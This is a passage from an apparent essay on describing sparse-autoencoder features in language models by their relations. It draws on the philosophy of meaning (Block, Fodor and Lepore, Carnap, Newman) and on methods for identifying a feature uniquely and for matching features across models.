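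All the methods that produced a hierarchy also showed an effect called soft absorption, in which a parent stays active but weakens as its child gets stronger. The correlation between parents and children was positive on average but negative in many families. How strongly a parent fires is therefore a poor guide to how strongly its concept is present when a child is also active. A description can more safely rely on whether the parent fires than on how strongly it does.

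Researchers can't tell from the numbers alone why some families passed the tests. The Matryoshka SAE grouped angels with birds, probably because of their wings. It also put swimming pools, fishing ponds and billiards under one parent, apparently because CLIP learned from captions that use the word "pool" for different things. Even a reliable parent may share only a word or a visual detail with its child, so researchers still have to look at examples from both to find out what the link means.

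## Deciding which relations belong in the description

Parents and children add to an already long list of possible relations. In a 26-layer model with 16,384 features per layer, one feature could have a virtual weight to or from about 410,000 others, not counting its companions or its connections through attention. Nobody could use a description that listed all of these, so a researcher has to leave most of them out. Philosophers who explain meaning through inference face a similar choice, and some think there is no principled way to make it.

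### Meaning as inferential role

According to inferential-role semantics, the meaning of an expression is its role in inference. Block (1993), in *Holism, Hyper-analyticity and Hyper-compositionality*, suggests writing the role of a sentence as a pair of sets, one of the inferences that lead to it and one of the inferences that lead from it. The role of a word is then the collection of these pairs for all the sentences that contain the word.

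The easiest case is "and". From "A and B", one may infer A and also B. From A and B as separate premises, one may infer "A and B". *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) reports that many supporters of the approach think these rules determine the word's meaning.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Meaning Holism* (2014) lists Wilfrid Sellars, Gilbert Harman, Ned Block and Robert Brandom among the philosophers who tie meaning to inference. Sellars also tied it to steps into language, such as from seeing a red thing to calling it red, and steps out of language, such as from deciding to act to acting. Harman and Block were interested in psychology, so they looked at the part a concept plays in a person's own thinking. For Brandom, inference is a social practice with rules. Someone who asserts a sentence is committed to what follows from it, and other people may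 ask what entitles the speaker to assert it.

### What corresponds to an inference in a network

A relational description is structured much like Block's pair of sets, since it lists what raises or lowers a feature and what the feature raises or lowers. Token anchors correspond to Sellars's steps into and out of language. Inhibition resembles incompatibility, as when y switches z off in the bracket theory.

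Unlike a statement, a feature's activation is neither true nor false. For example, when a "Texas" feature is active on a prompt about Dallas, its activation is not a claim that Dallas is in Texas.

Causal influence also differs from justification. When a person infers B from A, we can ask whether A supports B, but no such question arises when feature 12 raises feature 77 by 0.7. Training does supply a standard of success, because some connections improve the model's next-token predictions and others make them worse. But this standard doesn't measure whether an inference is sound. If a fallacy is common in the training text, a connection that helps the model repeat it will lower the model's loss.

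Brandom's followers regard this difference as decisive. *Asymmetric Communication* (2026) argues that people give expressions their content by offering and assessing reasons, so a richer internal representation doesn't bring a system closer to meaning. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) also questions whether the theory applies to language models, because their processing doesn't resemble the inferences the theory describes. Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill, however, argued in 2022 that conceptual roles make at least some of these models' outputs meaningful.

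Even a purely psychological version of the theory excludes some causes and effects. Block (1998), in *Holism*, notes that a depressing thought might weaken a person's immune system, an effect that has nothing to do with the thought's content. He defines a conceptual role as what remains of a functional role after removing such causes and effects. Interference between features may be the nearest equivalent to these in a network, but researchers have no general rule for what else to remove.

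A relational description can avoid the dispute about meaning by claiming only that a feature has certain causes and effects. Whether or not these count as inferences, we still have to decide which ones to include.

### How the holism objection works

Three views differ on how much of this web of relations determines a meaning. Atomists think each expression has its meaning independently of all the others. Molecularists think a few relations matter, so that "bachelor" depends on "unmarried" and "man" but not on "squirrel". Holists think all of them matter. *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models* observes that a list of separately labeled features suggests atomism. The bracket theory, with its five claims, is molecularist.

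The objection is that molecularism collapses into holism, and that holism has absurd consequences. For features, it goes like this:

1. A feature's connections identify it, at least in part.
2. No principled line separates the connections that identify it from the rest.
3. So all its connections identify it.
4. The same is true of every feature it connects to.
5. So a change to one connection changes the descriptions of the two features it links, then those of their neighbors, and so on through the network.
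6. Two separately trained models always differ somewhere, so no feature in one has the same description as any feature in the other.

For language, the equivalent conclusion is that people can't disagree. If one person infers danger from "rattling snake" and another doesn't, they mean different things by the words, so they aren't disputing the same claim. For the same reason, nobody could change their mind. Within one dictionary, researchers can use the index to identify which feature they are arguing about, but two models have no shared index.

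The spread in step 5 also assumes that every change in a feature's relations changes its description. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes a meaning from the facts that determine it, and notes that interconnected facts lead to full holism only if every change in them changes the meaning. A deliberately coarse description can stay the same when a connection changes. If the connection from x to z weakens from 0.7 to 0.6, "x raises z by at least 0.3" is still true, and the change spreads no further. But the researcher has to justify the cutoff and the choice of connections.

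### Fodor and Lepore's argument against drawing a line

Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore argued in a 1992 book that there is no such justification. The inference from "bachelor" to "unmarried" seems to be part of the word's meaning, whereas the inference from "bachelor" to "dislikes commitment" doesn't. Separating the two kinds of inference in general requires a distinction between analytic claims, which are true by meaning alone, and synthetic claims, which also depend on how the world is. The philosopher W. V. Quine had argued that nobody can draw this distinction without circularity. Fodor and Lepore concluded that if some inferences determine meaning, all of them do, and they preferred to deny that any do.

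In his 1998 article, Block calls it a fallacy to conclude that all relations count just because there is no principled line between those that do and those that don't. No exact number of hairs separates bald people from everyone else, but it doesn't follow that everyone is bald. Similarly, a connection of 0.7 can clearly belong in a description and one of 0.001 clearly not, even if nobody can say exactly where the boundary lies.

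Block still thinks the argument has some force. If only analytic inferences can determine meaning, and there are none, then holists have the same problem as molecularists. He therefore denies that an inference must be analytic to determine meaning. Similarly, including "feature 12 raises feature 77" in the description of feature 77 doesn't make the statement true by definition, because it reports a measurement that could have come out differently.

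Block concludes that even an accepted list of analytic truths would contain too few to distinguish "cat" from "dog". Cats are grown-up kittens and dogs are grown-up puppies, so the two definitions have the same pattern once we remove the words. A researcher who described a feature using only the few connections that seemed definitional might likewise fail to distinguish it from other features.

Brandom also replies that meaning depends on the inferences people should make. What people should infer from "gold" varies much less than what they do infer. This reply doesn't help with features, because there is no correct version of a causal connection to compare the actual one with.

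### Whether roles combine

Fodor and Lepore's second argument is that meanings are compositional and roles aren't, so meanings can't be roles. Meanings are compositional if the meanings of words determine the meaning of a phrase. Someone may infer "dangerous" from "rattling snake", although most snakes and most things that rattle are harmless. This inference seems to belong to the role of the phrase but not to the role of either word.

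Block replies that the role of "snake" can include the inference to "dangerous if rattling", so the roles of the words do determine the role of the phrase. Fodor and Lepore could object that this inference isn't part of the meaning of "snake", but that would assume holism is false, which is what they set out to prove.

A description that has to cover combinations of features should give each feature's contribution to its target, along with the target's threshold. Suppose a "danger" feature has a threshold of 0.6, and a "rattling" feature and a "snake" feature each add 0.4 to its input. Neither can activate danger alone, but together they add 0.8, which is enough. If we describe each feature only by what it can activate by itself, the descriptions of rattling and snake will both omit danger. If we record the strengths and the threshold, we can work out the combined effect.

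Block's solution is to include in each word's role every sentence that contains the word. The roles then combine almost trivially, but he acknowledges that this doesn't explain how a person represents words or builds thoughts from them. Likewise, a complete table of a network's weights determines the effect of every combination of features, but nobody could read it.

### Settling for similar roles

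Many holists accept that no two people mean exactly the same thing by a word, and argue that similar meanings are enough. Paul Churchland gave this idea a geometric form, often called state-space semantics. In this theory, a concept is a position in the space of a network's possible activations, and two concepts are similar if their positions are close.

Fodor and Lepore asked how this could work for two different networks. Closeness between positions is informative only within a single space, and two spaces are the same only if their dimensions mean the same thing. We would therefore still need to explain what makes the meanings of the dimensions the same. *All at Sea in Semantic Space* (Fodor and Lepore, 1999) continues this criticism and considers whether semantics can rely on similarity if philosophers can't make sense of "same meaning". Explaining similar meanings by shared beliefs raises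 the same problem. Two people may mean similar things by "cat" because they both believe that cats are mammals, but only if they already mean the same thing by "mammal".

Laakso and Cottrell (1998), in *How Can I Know What You Think?*, offered a way to compare networks without matching their dimensions. They give both networks the same inputs, measure the distance between every pair of activation patterns within each network, and calculate the correlation between the two lists of distances:

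similarity = correlation(distances in network X, distances in network Y)

With m inputs, each list has m(m − 1)/2 distances. Suppose that in one network the distance from red to purple is 1, from red to green is 3, and from purple to green is 2. If the same distances in another network are 2, 6 and 4, the correlation between the two lists is 1, even if the second network has ten times as many neurons.

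Laakso and Cottrell tested this on small networks that learned to sort 627 color samples into red, yellow, green, blue and purple. Each network received the colors in one of four encodings. Three represented measurements of the light, as decimals, binary digits or bell-shaped patterns, and the fourth was the sample's serial number in a list ordered by color. They trained five networks on each encoding, from different random starting points. Correlations between networks were above 0.87 for the same encoding, above 0.8 across the three measurement-based encodings, and somewhat lower when one of the networks had learned from serial numbers. Networks with different numbers of hidden neurons also developed similar representations. Laakso and Cottrell published a fuller account in 2000, and Townsend (2023) later extended the method to networks with a wider range of settings.

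These results rebut the claim that nobody could ever compare two such spaces, but they are weaker evidence that networks naturally arrive at the same concepts. The decimal and bell-shaped inputs were almost perfectly correlated before any training, and each had a correlation of about 0.6 with the binary inputs. All the networks also learned the same five labels, which encouraged them to put samples of the same color close together.

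The method compares networks' responses to inputs without examining how the networks produce them. Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues warn that such comparisons can lead to wrong conclusions about mechanism. A relational description therefore can't rely on similar distances in place of similar causes and effects.

### How far a change spreads

If the holism objection is right, small changes will spread everywhere. Grindrod, Porter and Hansen (2024) tested this on words by adding text to a language model's training data (*Distributional Semantics, Holism, and the Instability of Meaning*). They treat a word's meaning as its relations to nearby words, so a word's coordinates can change while its meaning stays the same.

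Researchers first built a simple model from Gertrude Stein's novel *The Making of Americans* (about 522,000 words), then added an Ernest Hemingway story of under 1,500 words. Every similarity score they listed for "know" changed slightly, but its nine nearest neighbors stayed the same and in the same order. "Glass", which Stein used twice and Hemingway used five times in his story about a café, changed completely. Its nearest neighbors went from "chandeliers" and "prisms" to "saucer" and "waiter".

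A larger test gave similar results. The researchers trained one model on about 143 million words of Wikipedia and another on the same text plus 21 million words of philosophy. The ten nearest neighbors of "can" were the same in both models, with only the last two swapped. "Atomism", which appeared 9 times in the Wikipedia text and 662 times in the philosophy text, kept seven of its ten nearest neighbors. Randomness in training may explain some of these differences.

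So in these models everything changes a little, as the holist predicts, but the strongest relations of common words hardly change. Rare words are less stable, and rare features may be too. The study also does not settle how similar two meanings must be. Grindrod and colleagues suggest that successful communication may be a matter of degree, or that researchers could find the limit by observing when people complain of being misunderstood. Block admits that nobody has specified the dimensions of similarity.

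### Choosing a threshold, a range of inputs or a purpose

Without a general rule, a researcher can make a reasonable choice of relations and state what it leaves out. In the invented dictionary with the bracket features, feature 58, which the token "." raises, had a connection of −0.4 to feature 77 that was left out of the bracket theory. Whether that connection belongs in the description of feature 77 depends on the researcher's criterion for choosing relations.

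A connection with a weight between 0.3 and 0.5 is included if the threshold is 0.3 but not if it is 0.5. No measurement favors one threshold over the other, so with this method the boundary is a convention, as the holist claims. Two researchers could agree on every measurement and still write different descriptions. They can reduce this problem by using both thresholds and marking the connections that pass only the lower one. *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models* raises the possibility of a less arbitrary cutoff, because a model may treat sufficiently weak activations as noise. If so, researchers could measure the activation level below which later layers stop responding.

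Another option is to keep connections that have an effect across many kinds of input. Suppose feature 58 is active on periods that end sentences but rarely on periods in file names. The connection with feature 58 then matters in prose and hardly at all in code, so a description meant to cover both would omit it or state the condition. Under this approach, what the feature does on a particular prompt may depend on relations missing from its description. Like TWERA, the approach can also favor connections with features that are active almost everywhere.

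A researcher can also include only the relations relevant to a stated purpose. Someone who wants to predict when the model closes a bracket in prose needs feature 58, while someone studying how it completes code may not. The philosopher Akeel Bilgrami defends a similar view of meaning. If someone offers you sugar for your coffee, it matters that you both believe sugar is sweet, but your other beliefs about sugar are irrelevant. This is a larger concession, because a feature no longer has one correct description, only descriptions for different purposes. And if the purpose is to discover unexpected behavior, nobody knows in advance which relations are relevant.

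Stability across inputs is probably the best criterion to start with for a general description, since it at least depends on how the model behaves. It still needs a threshold for how large an effect must be. The purpose of the description can then justify adding connections that matter only in certain contexts.

### Roles that include the world

So far, all the relations have been inside the network or at its tokens. In 1990 the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad argued that relations among symbols can't give them meaning. In his example, a system starts with no language and has only a Chinese dictionary written in Chinese. It can look up any word, but it finds only more words. Harnad called the question of how symbols connect to things the symbol grounding problem.

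Token anchors get around this problem for a human reader, but not for the network, which receives only tokens.

Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, apply Harnad's question to language models, which compute with vectors instead of symbols. They distinguish five things that people call grounding, including:

- relational grounding, which connects a representation to other representations, as inferential-role semantics does;
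- sensorimotor grounding, which connects it to representations of sights, sounds or movements;
- referential grounding, which connects it to the thing it represents.

Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that only referential grounding solves the problem. Harnad's own solution was sensorimotor, but connecting "dog" to an internal image of a dog only connects one representation to another. It doesn't explain what makes the image represent dogs. So adding images to a model's training isn't sufficient, and Coelho Mollo and Millière think it isn't necessary either. They argue that some models trained only on text have the right causal and historical relations to the world, particularly models that developers have fine-tuned with human feedback.

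Block distinguishes "short-arm" roles, which stop at the skin, from roles that extend into the world, which Harman favored. Hilary Putnam's Twin Earth example shows the difference. Twin Earth is exactly like Earth, except that the liquid in its rivers and taps is a different chemical, XYZ. A person on Earth and their double on Twin Earth are the same inside, but "water" refers to H₂O for one and XYZ for the other. Suppose engineers on both planets trained identical language models on identical text. The "water" feature would have the same connections in both models, so a description confined to the network couldn't settle which liquid the feature represents, if it represents either.

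Such a description would still predict both models' outputs equally well, so a short-arm role is enough to explain how a network behaves. A claim that a feature represents the actual Golden Gate Bridge also depends on the feature's relations to the world, some of which researchers can measure directly. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* cites work by Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark, who found directions in Llama-2 models that track real locations and dates. But the models learned these from text, and many theories of reference also require action or participation in a community. A description can report the match between a feature and real locations as a separate finding, without treating it as proof of reference.

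### Work that no single feature does

A description could include every relation between features and still omit part of what the network does. In 2024 Lewis Smith, a researcher at Google DeepMind, wrote that there is good evidence that networks represent some things as directions, but that they probably don't represent everything this way. If they did, a large enough catalog of features would describe the whole computation.

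The argument draws on the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who held that a system can have knowledge without storing it as an explicit representation. If a network looks up a stored rule for how a knight moves in chess, something must then apply that rule. If applying a rule always required another stored rule, the process would never end. At some point the network must behave correctly without looking up another rule, and a collection of small mechanisms may produce this behavior without any feature that represents how knights move.

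Smith's clearest example is AlphaZero, a chess program that examines many possible continuations before it moves. It may choose a move because of the whole search, with no internal variable that contains the reason. However, AlphaZero's designers built the search in, and Smith would be surprised to find a literal search like this inside a language model. The example shows that a system can work this way, but it doesn't show how much of a language model works like this.

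Even a dictionary that reconstructs a network's activations accurately might build them from pieces that the network doesn't use as units. *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models* compares features to strips of paper. If you print every English word on its own sheet and cut each sheet into ten columns, you can rebuild many words from the same strips, but the strips aren't parts of the words' meanings.

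Smith's argument also supports describing features by their roles. A feature might count how many times the network has repeated some internal step. It would correspond to nothing in the input or output, so text examples wouldn't explain it. A researcher would have to know what procedure the count was used in. If other features carried out that procedure, a list of the feature's connections to them could reveal it. If many small mechanisms carried it out together, the researcher would have to describe the procedure and state what the feature contributes to it.

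## Checking that the description fits only one feature

A description that leaves out most of a feature's relations may also fit other features. In 1928, Carnap and Newman reached nearly opposite conclusions about whether relations alone can identify anything. In *Der logische Aufbau der Welt* ("The Logical Structure of the World"), Carnap held that science can identify its objects by their place in a structure. In *Mr. Russell's "Causal Theory of Perception"*, Newman argued that a purely structural description conveys almost nothing except how many things there are.

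### Carnap's railway map

Carnap imagined a map of the Eurasian railway network with a point for each station and a line for each connection, but no names and no true distances. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Rudolf Carnap* quotes his method for working out which point is which station by comparing the map with the actual railway:

1. Find the junctions where the most lines meet. Suppose there are twenty junctions with eight lines each.
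2. For each junction, count the stations on each line before the next junction. Hardly any two junctions will have the same eight numbers.
3. If some do, compare their neighboring junctions in the same way.

Two stations might still match after a survey of the whole railway network. Carnap called such points "homotopic" and looked for a difference in their other relations. If no relation known to science separated them, he concluded that science couldn't distinguish them.

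Carnap used the same approach to define the senses, describing sight as the only sense with five dimensions: two for position in the visual field and three for a color's hue, saturation and brightness. But Nelson Goodman pointed out in 1951 that the standard definition of dimension gives any finite set a dimension of zero, and Carnap had assumed a finite set of experiences. All the senses would then have the same dimension, so the description wouldn't pick out sight. It seemed unique because Carnap hadn't correctly checked what else would fit it.

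### Newman's objection

Newman was responding to Bertrand Russell, who had argued in *The Analysis of Matter* (1927) that we know only the structure of the world beyond our perceptions. Two systems have the same structure if we can pair up their members so that two members of one are related exactly when their partners in the other are. For example, a group of people has the same structure as a diagram with a dot for each person and a line between each pair of acquaintances.

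If we know nothing about a relation except its structure, our knowledge of the world amounts to this:

There is a relation R such that the world has structure W with respect to R.

Newman objected that any collection with the right number of members satisfies this claim. For example, if W links one object to each of three others and contains no other links, we can take any four objects a, α, β and γ and define R as the relation that holds between a and each of α, β and γ.

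Newman argued that limiting the claim to real relations, rather than lists of pairs like R, does not avoid the objection, because "denoted by letters of different alphabets" is a real, though trivial, relation that links exactly the same pairs as R.

Russell conceded in a letter that his statements had been "either false or trivial". He wrote that he had always assumed that perceived and unperceived events stand in a relation that people can also perceive. *Well-Ordering in the Russell–Newman Controversy* (Landini, 2017) argues that the published letter is missing a crucial "not", so the letter may not show exactly how Russell understood the objection.

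In *The Concept of Structure in The Analysis of Matter* (1985), William Demopoulos and Michael Friedman extended the objection to Ramsey sentences. They explain that if a theory is consistent and all its observational consequences are true, its Ramsey sentence is also true, provided that the world contains the right number of things. The Ramsey sentence therefore adds only a claim about how many things there are to the theory's observational consequences.

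The bracket theory's Ramsey sentence avoided this because it kept words such as "switches on". Suppose we leave out the tokens and replace the relations with variables too:

There are three different features. Relation S links the first to the third, and relation T links the second to the third.

Any three features in any dictionary satisfy this sentence, even if they have no effect on one another. We can let S be the relation that holds only between the first and third, and T the relation that holds only between the second and third.

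### Restricting the relations

Carnap had noticed a similar problem in the *Aufbau*. Rearranging the basic elements can create a new relation with the same structure as the original. He therefore required relations to be "founded", meaning that they correspond to something natural that people can experience. But he also wanted to define everything in purely logical terms, so he proposed to treat "founded" as a logical term, which Demopoulos and Friedman call absurd.

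In *Putnam's Paradox*, Lewis (1984) defended a similar restriction without treating it as logic. He held that some things and classes are better candidates for reference than others because their boundaries follow real similarities and differences in nature. The class of silver things is a better candidate than the class of metal things, which is better than the class of green things. An object made up of the coffee in his cup, a nearby sparrow and his left shoe is a poor candidate. If a theory's terms must refer to good candidates, the theory can be false even when the world contains enough things.

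Hilary Putnam argued that any such restriction is just more theory, whose words also need interpreting. Lewis replied that the interpretation itself has to obey the restriction, and that it isn't enough for a sentence about the restriction to be true.

A different reply is to keep any term that applies to both observable and unobservable things, such as "extended", instead of replacing it with a variable. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Structural Realism* (2007), Demopoulos responded that the Ramsey sentence would still add only a claim about how many things there are to the theory's observational content. Another reply, from Joseph Melia and Juha Saatsi, is to add phrases such as "it is physically necessary that". *Melia and Saatsi on structural realism* (Yudell, 2010) argues that this proposal still needs natural properties.

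### Why measured relations are different

Newman's objection doesn't apply to a description that specifies which relations it uses. He accepted that statements about structure are informative when they concern a "given, definite, relation". A virtual weight is such a relation, since anyone can calculate it from the two features' vectors. A researcher can therefore look for three features with the specified weights between them and find none.

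"Raises" is also like "extended", because both tokens and features can raise a feature. Demopoulos's response is not much of a problem here, because the measured weights are among the observations.

Lutz (2017) distinguishes two readings of Newman's objection in *Newman's Objection is Dead; Long Live Newman's Objection!* In the first, we replace every nonlogical term with a variable and know only how many objects there are. In the second, we know the structure itself, so we know a great deal about how the objects are related, but not which is which. A researcher who has all of a network's weights but no names for its features is in a position much like the second.

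Newman's problem partly returns if the researcher can choose the features freely. Suppose a description of a GPT-2 feature specifies its virtual weights from 768 earlier features whose decoder vectors are linearly independent. The residual stream has 768 dimensions, so for any 768 numbers, exactly one vector has those dot products with the decoder vectors. If any direction could count as a feature, the description would fit one whatever its numbers were. The researcher should therefore search only the directions in a trained dictionary. This limits the candidates much as Lewis's restriction does, although a dictionary's directions may not be the network's own units. For the same reason, the researcher shouldn't form arbitrary supernodes just to make a description fit.

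### When swapping features changes nothing

Even if we specify every relation, two features may have identical places in the structure, like Carnap's homotopic stations. Mathematicians describe such cases with automorphisms. A graph is a set of nodes with links between them, and an automorphism is a rearrangement of the nodes that leaves the pattern of links unchanged. For a network with virtual weights V, a rearrangement σ is an automorphism if, for every pair of features i and j,

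V(σ(i), σ(j)) = V(i, j)

The identity map, which leaves every node in place, is always an automorphism. If another automorphism moves feature i to the place of feature j, any description that fits i and uses only these weights also fits j, however many of them it includes.

One of Newman's examples has this kind of symmetry. In a group of four people, A knows B, B knows C, C knows D and D knows A, and no other pair is acquainted. We can draw the group as a square, which has eight automorphisms: four rotations (including one that moves nothing) and four reflections. No description of who knows whom can pick out one person. If we name A, we can identify C as the only person A doesn't know, but B and D are still interchangeable until we name one of them too.

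A graph can contain two distinct nodes that are interchangeable. Leitgeb and Ladyman argue in *Criteria of Identity and Structuralist Ontology* that nothing besides the graph's structure accounts for the difference between such nodes. Two interchangeable features in a feature dictionary would still have different indices.

### Adding square brackets

We can add a second copy of the bracket network, for square brackets. The token "[" raises x′, and "]" raises y′. Feature x′ switches z′ on, y′ switches z′ off, and z′ raises the score of "]". The copies are not connected to each other, and their corresponding connections have the same strength.

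Without the tokens, each copy contains one feature that switches a second on and a third that switches the second off. Swapping x with x′, y with y′, and z with z′ leaves these relations unchanged. This swap is the only automorphism besides the identity, because the three features in each copy have different roles. A description can therefore distinguish x from y, but not x from x′.

A single anchor removes this symmetry. Suppose we add that "(" raises x and doesn't raise x′:

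| Feature | Description without tokens | Description with one anchor |
|---|---|---|
| x | Switches a feature on | Switches a feature on and is raised by "(" |
| z | One feature switches it on, another switches it off | x switches it on |
| y | Switches a feature off | Switches z off |
| x′ | Same as x | The other feature that switches a feature on |
| z′ | Same as z | x′ switches it on |
| y′ | Same as y | Switches z′ off |

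The anchor identifies all six features, though it mentions only one of them. So a feature in a middle layer doesn't need its own token anchor if its relations connect it to a feature that has one. But the anchor has to name the token, because "some token raises x" would be equally true of x′. An anchor that fits both copies, such as "a punctuation mark raises x", would also leave the symmetry in place.

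One anchor isn't always enough. With a third copy for curly brackets, there would be 3 × 2 × 1 = 6 automorphisms. Naming "(" would identify the first copy, but the other two would still be interchangeable, so we would need a second anchor. Identifying every feature in k identical copies of this network requires k − 1 anchors.

Exact symmetry is unlikely in a trained network because two weights are almost never exactly equal. But a description with cutoffs ignores small differences. If x raises z by 0.70 and x′ raises z′ by 0.65, both connections satisfy "at least 0.3", so the description fits x and x′ equally well.

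### Searching the dictionary for rivals

To find out whether a description fits only one feature, a researcher can search the dictionary:

1. Write down each condition with its measure and cutoff, and the text sample if it depends on one.
2. Find all the features that meet the conditions. Start with the condition that the fewest features meet, often a token anchor, and follow the connections from there.
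3. Count the features that fit the role of interest. If two trios satisfy the bracket theory but share the same z, then z is still unique.
4. If several features fit, look for a relation that distinguishes them, add it and search again. If none fits, relax the least reliable condition.
5. Stop when one feature remains, or when the remaining features don't differ in any way that matters for the description.

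The second step saves a lot of work, because a dictionary of 16,384 features contains about 4.4 trillion ordered trios but perhaps only a few dozen features that "(" raises strongly.

Here is an invented search for the feature z in such a dictionary:

| Conditions so far | Features that fit |
|---|---|
| One feature switches it on and another switches it off | 412 |
| It also raises the score of ")" | 2 |
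| "(" also raises the feature that switches it on | 1 |

The second condition excludes the square-bracket feature but not a feature for emoticons such as ":)". The third excludes the emoticon feature, because ":" raises the feature that switches it on.

A rough calculation shows how many conditions a description might need. If 1% of features meet each condition and the conditions are independent, the expected number of accidental fits is

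N × 0.01ᵏ

where N is the number of features and k is the number of conditions. For 16,384 features, two conditions leave about 1.6 accidental fits and three leave about 0.016. For the 34 million features in the largest Claude 3 Sonnet dictionary, three conditions leave about 34 and four leave about 0.34. Real conditions often overlap. For example, a feature that fires with a narrow child feature will usually fire with the child's parent too, so adding the parent may exclude hardly any rivals. The researcher therefore has to count the features that fit instead of relying on this formula.

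Dead features can also raise the count. They have virtual weights even though they never fire, so they may meet conditions based only on weights. Requiring each matching feature to fire on some text excludes them.

Sometimes two nearly identical features fit the description. A researcher can then report both instead of adding an unimportant relation to exclude one, just as Lewis let a term be indeterminate between very similar realizers.

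### How exact the numbers should be

Very exact numbers can easily make a description unique. Suppose we take the dot product of every encoder vector with the same random vector and record the results to six decimal places. If the results are spread evenly between −1 and 1, there are about two million possible values for 16,384 features, so a given feature has less than a 1% chance of sharing its value with another. But we would learn nothing about the feature's role from this value, because the random vector has no meaning.

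An exact virtual weight can identify a feature without being informative, because other features' weights may differ from it only in a distant decimal place. The description "some earlier feature raises it" is too broad, since it is true of nearly every feature. A useful description has to exclude other features on the basis of clear differences in their connections.

A researcher can check this by repeating the search with different tolerances. Suppose the description gives the strengths of z's connections, and the search allows each strength to differ by a set amount. If only feature 77 fits at every tolerance up to 0.3, the description identifies it by large differences from other features. If another feature also fits at 0.01, the description depends on small differences, and the researcher should look for another relation instead of adding more decimal places.

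The tolerance also has to allow for measurement error. Virtual weights have almost none, but TWERA and co-activation depend on the text sample. In the earlier co-activation example, feature B fired on 60% of the 200 tokens where feature A did. If the tokens were independent, the standard error would be

√(0.6 × 0.4 / 200) ≈ 0.035

or about 3.5 percentage points. Nearby tokens aren't independent, so the true error is probably larger. A condition that requires between 59% and 61% could exclude feature B on the next sample by chance.

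A researcher can add relations to a description until only one feature fits, but the result may not hold on other text. With hundreds of thousands of relations to choose from, they can almost always find one that separates two features, even if the difference is an accident of the sample. They should therefore choose the relations using one body of text, then repeat the search on another and check that the same feature is still the only one that fits.

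## Finding the same feature in another dictionary or model

A description that fits only one feature in its own dictionary should also help researchers find that feature in other dictionaries, where its index is no use. If two dictionaries describe the same layer of the same model, researchers can compare the features' directions. Separately trained models use different coordinates, and often different numbers of dimensions, so researchers have to compare features by their relations to other features or by when they are active.

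### Describe, search, verify

The procedure extends the search for rivals to another system:

1. Describe the feature by its token anchors and strongest connections. Leave out exceptions caused by absorption.
2. Put the connection strengths on a scale that both systems share.
3. Search the new system for candidates as before, starting from the token anchors.
4. Choose the set of features that fits best as a whole, since a candidate for z is only as good as the candidates for x and y.
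5. Run both systems on text that played no part in the search, and check whether the matched features are active in the same places.

The second step is necessary because the same feature can have different virtual weights in different dictionaries or models. If a researcher doubles a feature's encoder vector and offset and halves its decoder vector, a ReLU SAE produces the same output, but every virtual weight into the feature doubles. Paulo and Belrose (2025) point out in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* that standard training prevents this rescaling by fixing the length of each decoder vector. Two models may still differ in overall scale, so "among the five strongest inputs" is a safer condition than "a weight of at least 0.3".

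For the last step, suppose feature 77 fires on 1,000 tokens of new text, its candidate match in the other dictionary fires on 900, and both fire on 850. At least one of them fires on 1,050 tokens, so their Jaccard similarity is 850 / 1,050 ≈ 0.81, which is strong evidence that two rare features match. If the models split text into tokens differently, the researcher has to compare words or passages instead.

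### Matching concepts by distances alone

In *Using relations within conceptual systems to translate across conceptual systems*, Goldstone and Rogosky (2002) tested whether relations alone can identify a concept's counterpart in another system. They were answering Fodor's objection that people with different beliefs could never share a concept. Their program, ABSURDIST, tries to match concepts between two systems using only the distances between concepts within each system.

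For each concept q in system A and x in system B, the program keeps a score C(q, x) between 0 and 1, which starts near 0.5. It repeatedly adjusts the score up or down according to

N(q, x) = αE(q, x) + βR(q, x) − χI(q, x)

E is any outside evidence for the match, R is the agreement between the two concepts' relations, and I is competition from rival matches. The weights α, β and χ add up to 1. The relation term is

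R(q, x) = Σ S(D(q, r), D(x, y)) · C(r, y) / (min(m, n) − 1)

The sum covers every concept r in A other than q and every concept y in B other than x. D is distance, and m and n are the sizes of the systems. S is e^(−difference between the two distances), so it is 1 when the distances are equal and about 0.14 when they are 7 and 9. The match between q and x gains support when q is as far from r as x is from y, provided r already seems to match y.

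To test the program, Goldstone and Rogosky scattered points on a plane, copied them with small random shifts, and had the program match the copies to the originals. They repeated this 1,000 times for each setting. With shifts of 0.3%, the program matched every point correctly in fewer than half of the runs with three points, 74% of those with five, and 92% of those with fifteen. Larger sets were easier to match because each point had more distances to distinguish it from the others.

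With shifts of 0.6%, the rate for fifteen points fell to 17%. That is far better than random guessing, which would succeed about once in 1.3 trillion attempts, but it is a steep drop for a small change. One reason may be that S falls sharply when two distances differ even slightly. The plane was 1,000 units wide, yet S is only 0.007 for two distances that differ by 5.

At the 0.6% level, the program got 31% of the individual matches right with fifteen points. Giving it one correct match to start from would have raised accuracy to (0.31 × 14 + 1) / 15 ≈ 35.6% if this had fixed only that match. The actual gain was much larger, and the additional benefit generally grew with the size of the system. Token anchors could help a search for features in the same way.

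Every point in these main tests had a true counterpart, which features often lack. In a small example where only three of four concepts corresponded, the program matched those three and left the fourth unmatched. Brett Roads and Bradley Love extended the idea in *Learning as the Unsupervised Alignment of Conceptual Systems* (2019), which treats learning itself as aligning systems of concepts without labels.

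### Shared anchors

If researchers already know many matches, they can compare everything else with those. Moschella, Maiorca and colleagues (2022), in *Relative representations enable zero-shot latent space communication*, replace an item's vector with a list of its cosine similarities to k anchor items:

r(x) = (cos(x, a₁), cos(x, a₂), …, cos(x, aₖ))

Suppose an item points at 30° and two anchors point at 0° and 90°. The item's relative representation is (cos 30°, cos 60°) ≈ (0.87, 0.50). If another network learns the same arrangement rotated by 40°, all three vectors change but the two cosines don't. Reflecting or rescaling the whole space also leaves the cosines unchanged.

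Moschella and colleagues tried this on two sets of word vectors, FastText and Word2Vec, with about 20,000 words in common and 300 random words as anchors. They took each word's representation from one set and ranked the representations in the other set by similarity to it. The score was 1 if the same word came first, ½ if it came second, and so on. The average was 0.00 with the original vectors, and 0.94 or 0.98 with relative representations, depending on the direction of the search. Only about five of a word's ten nearest neighbors were typically the same in both sets. So a search with enough anchors can find the right item even when many of its closest relations have changed.

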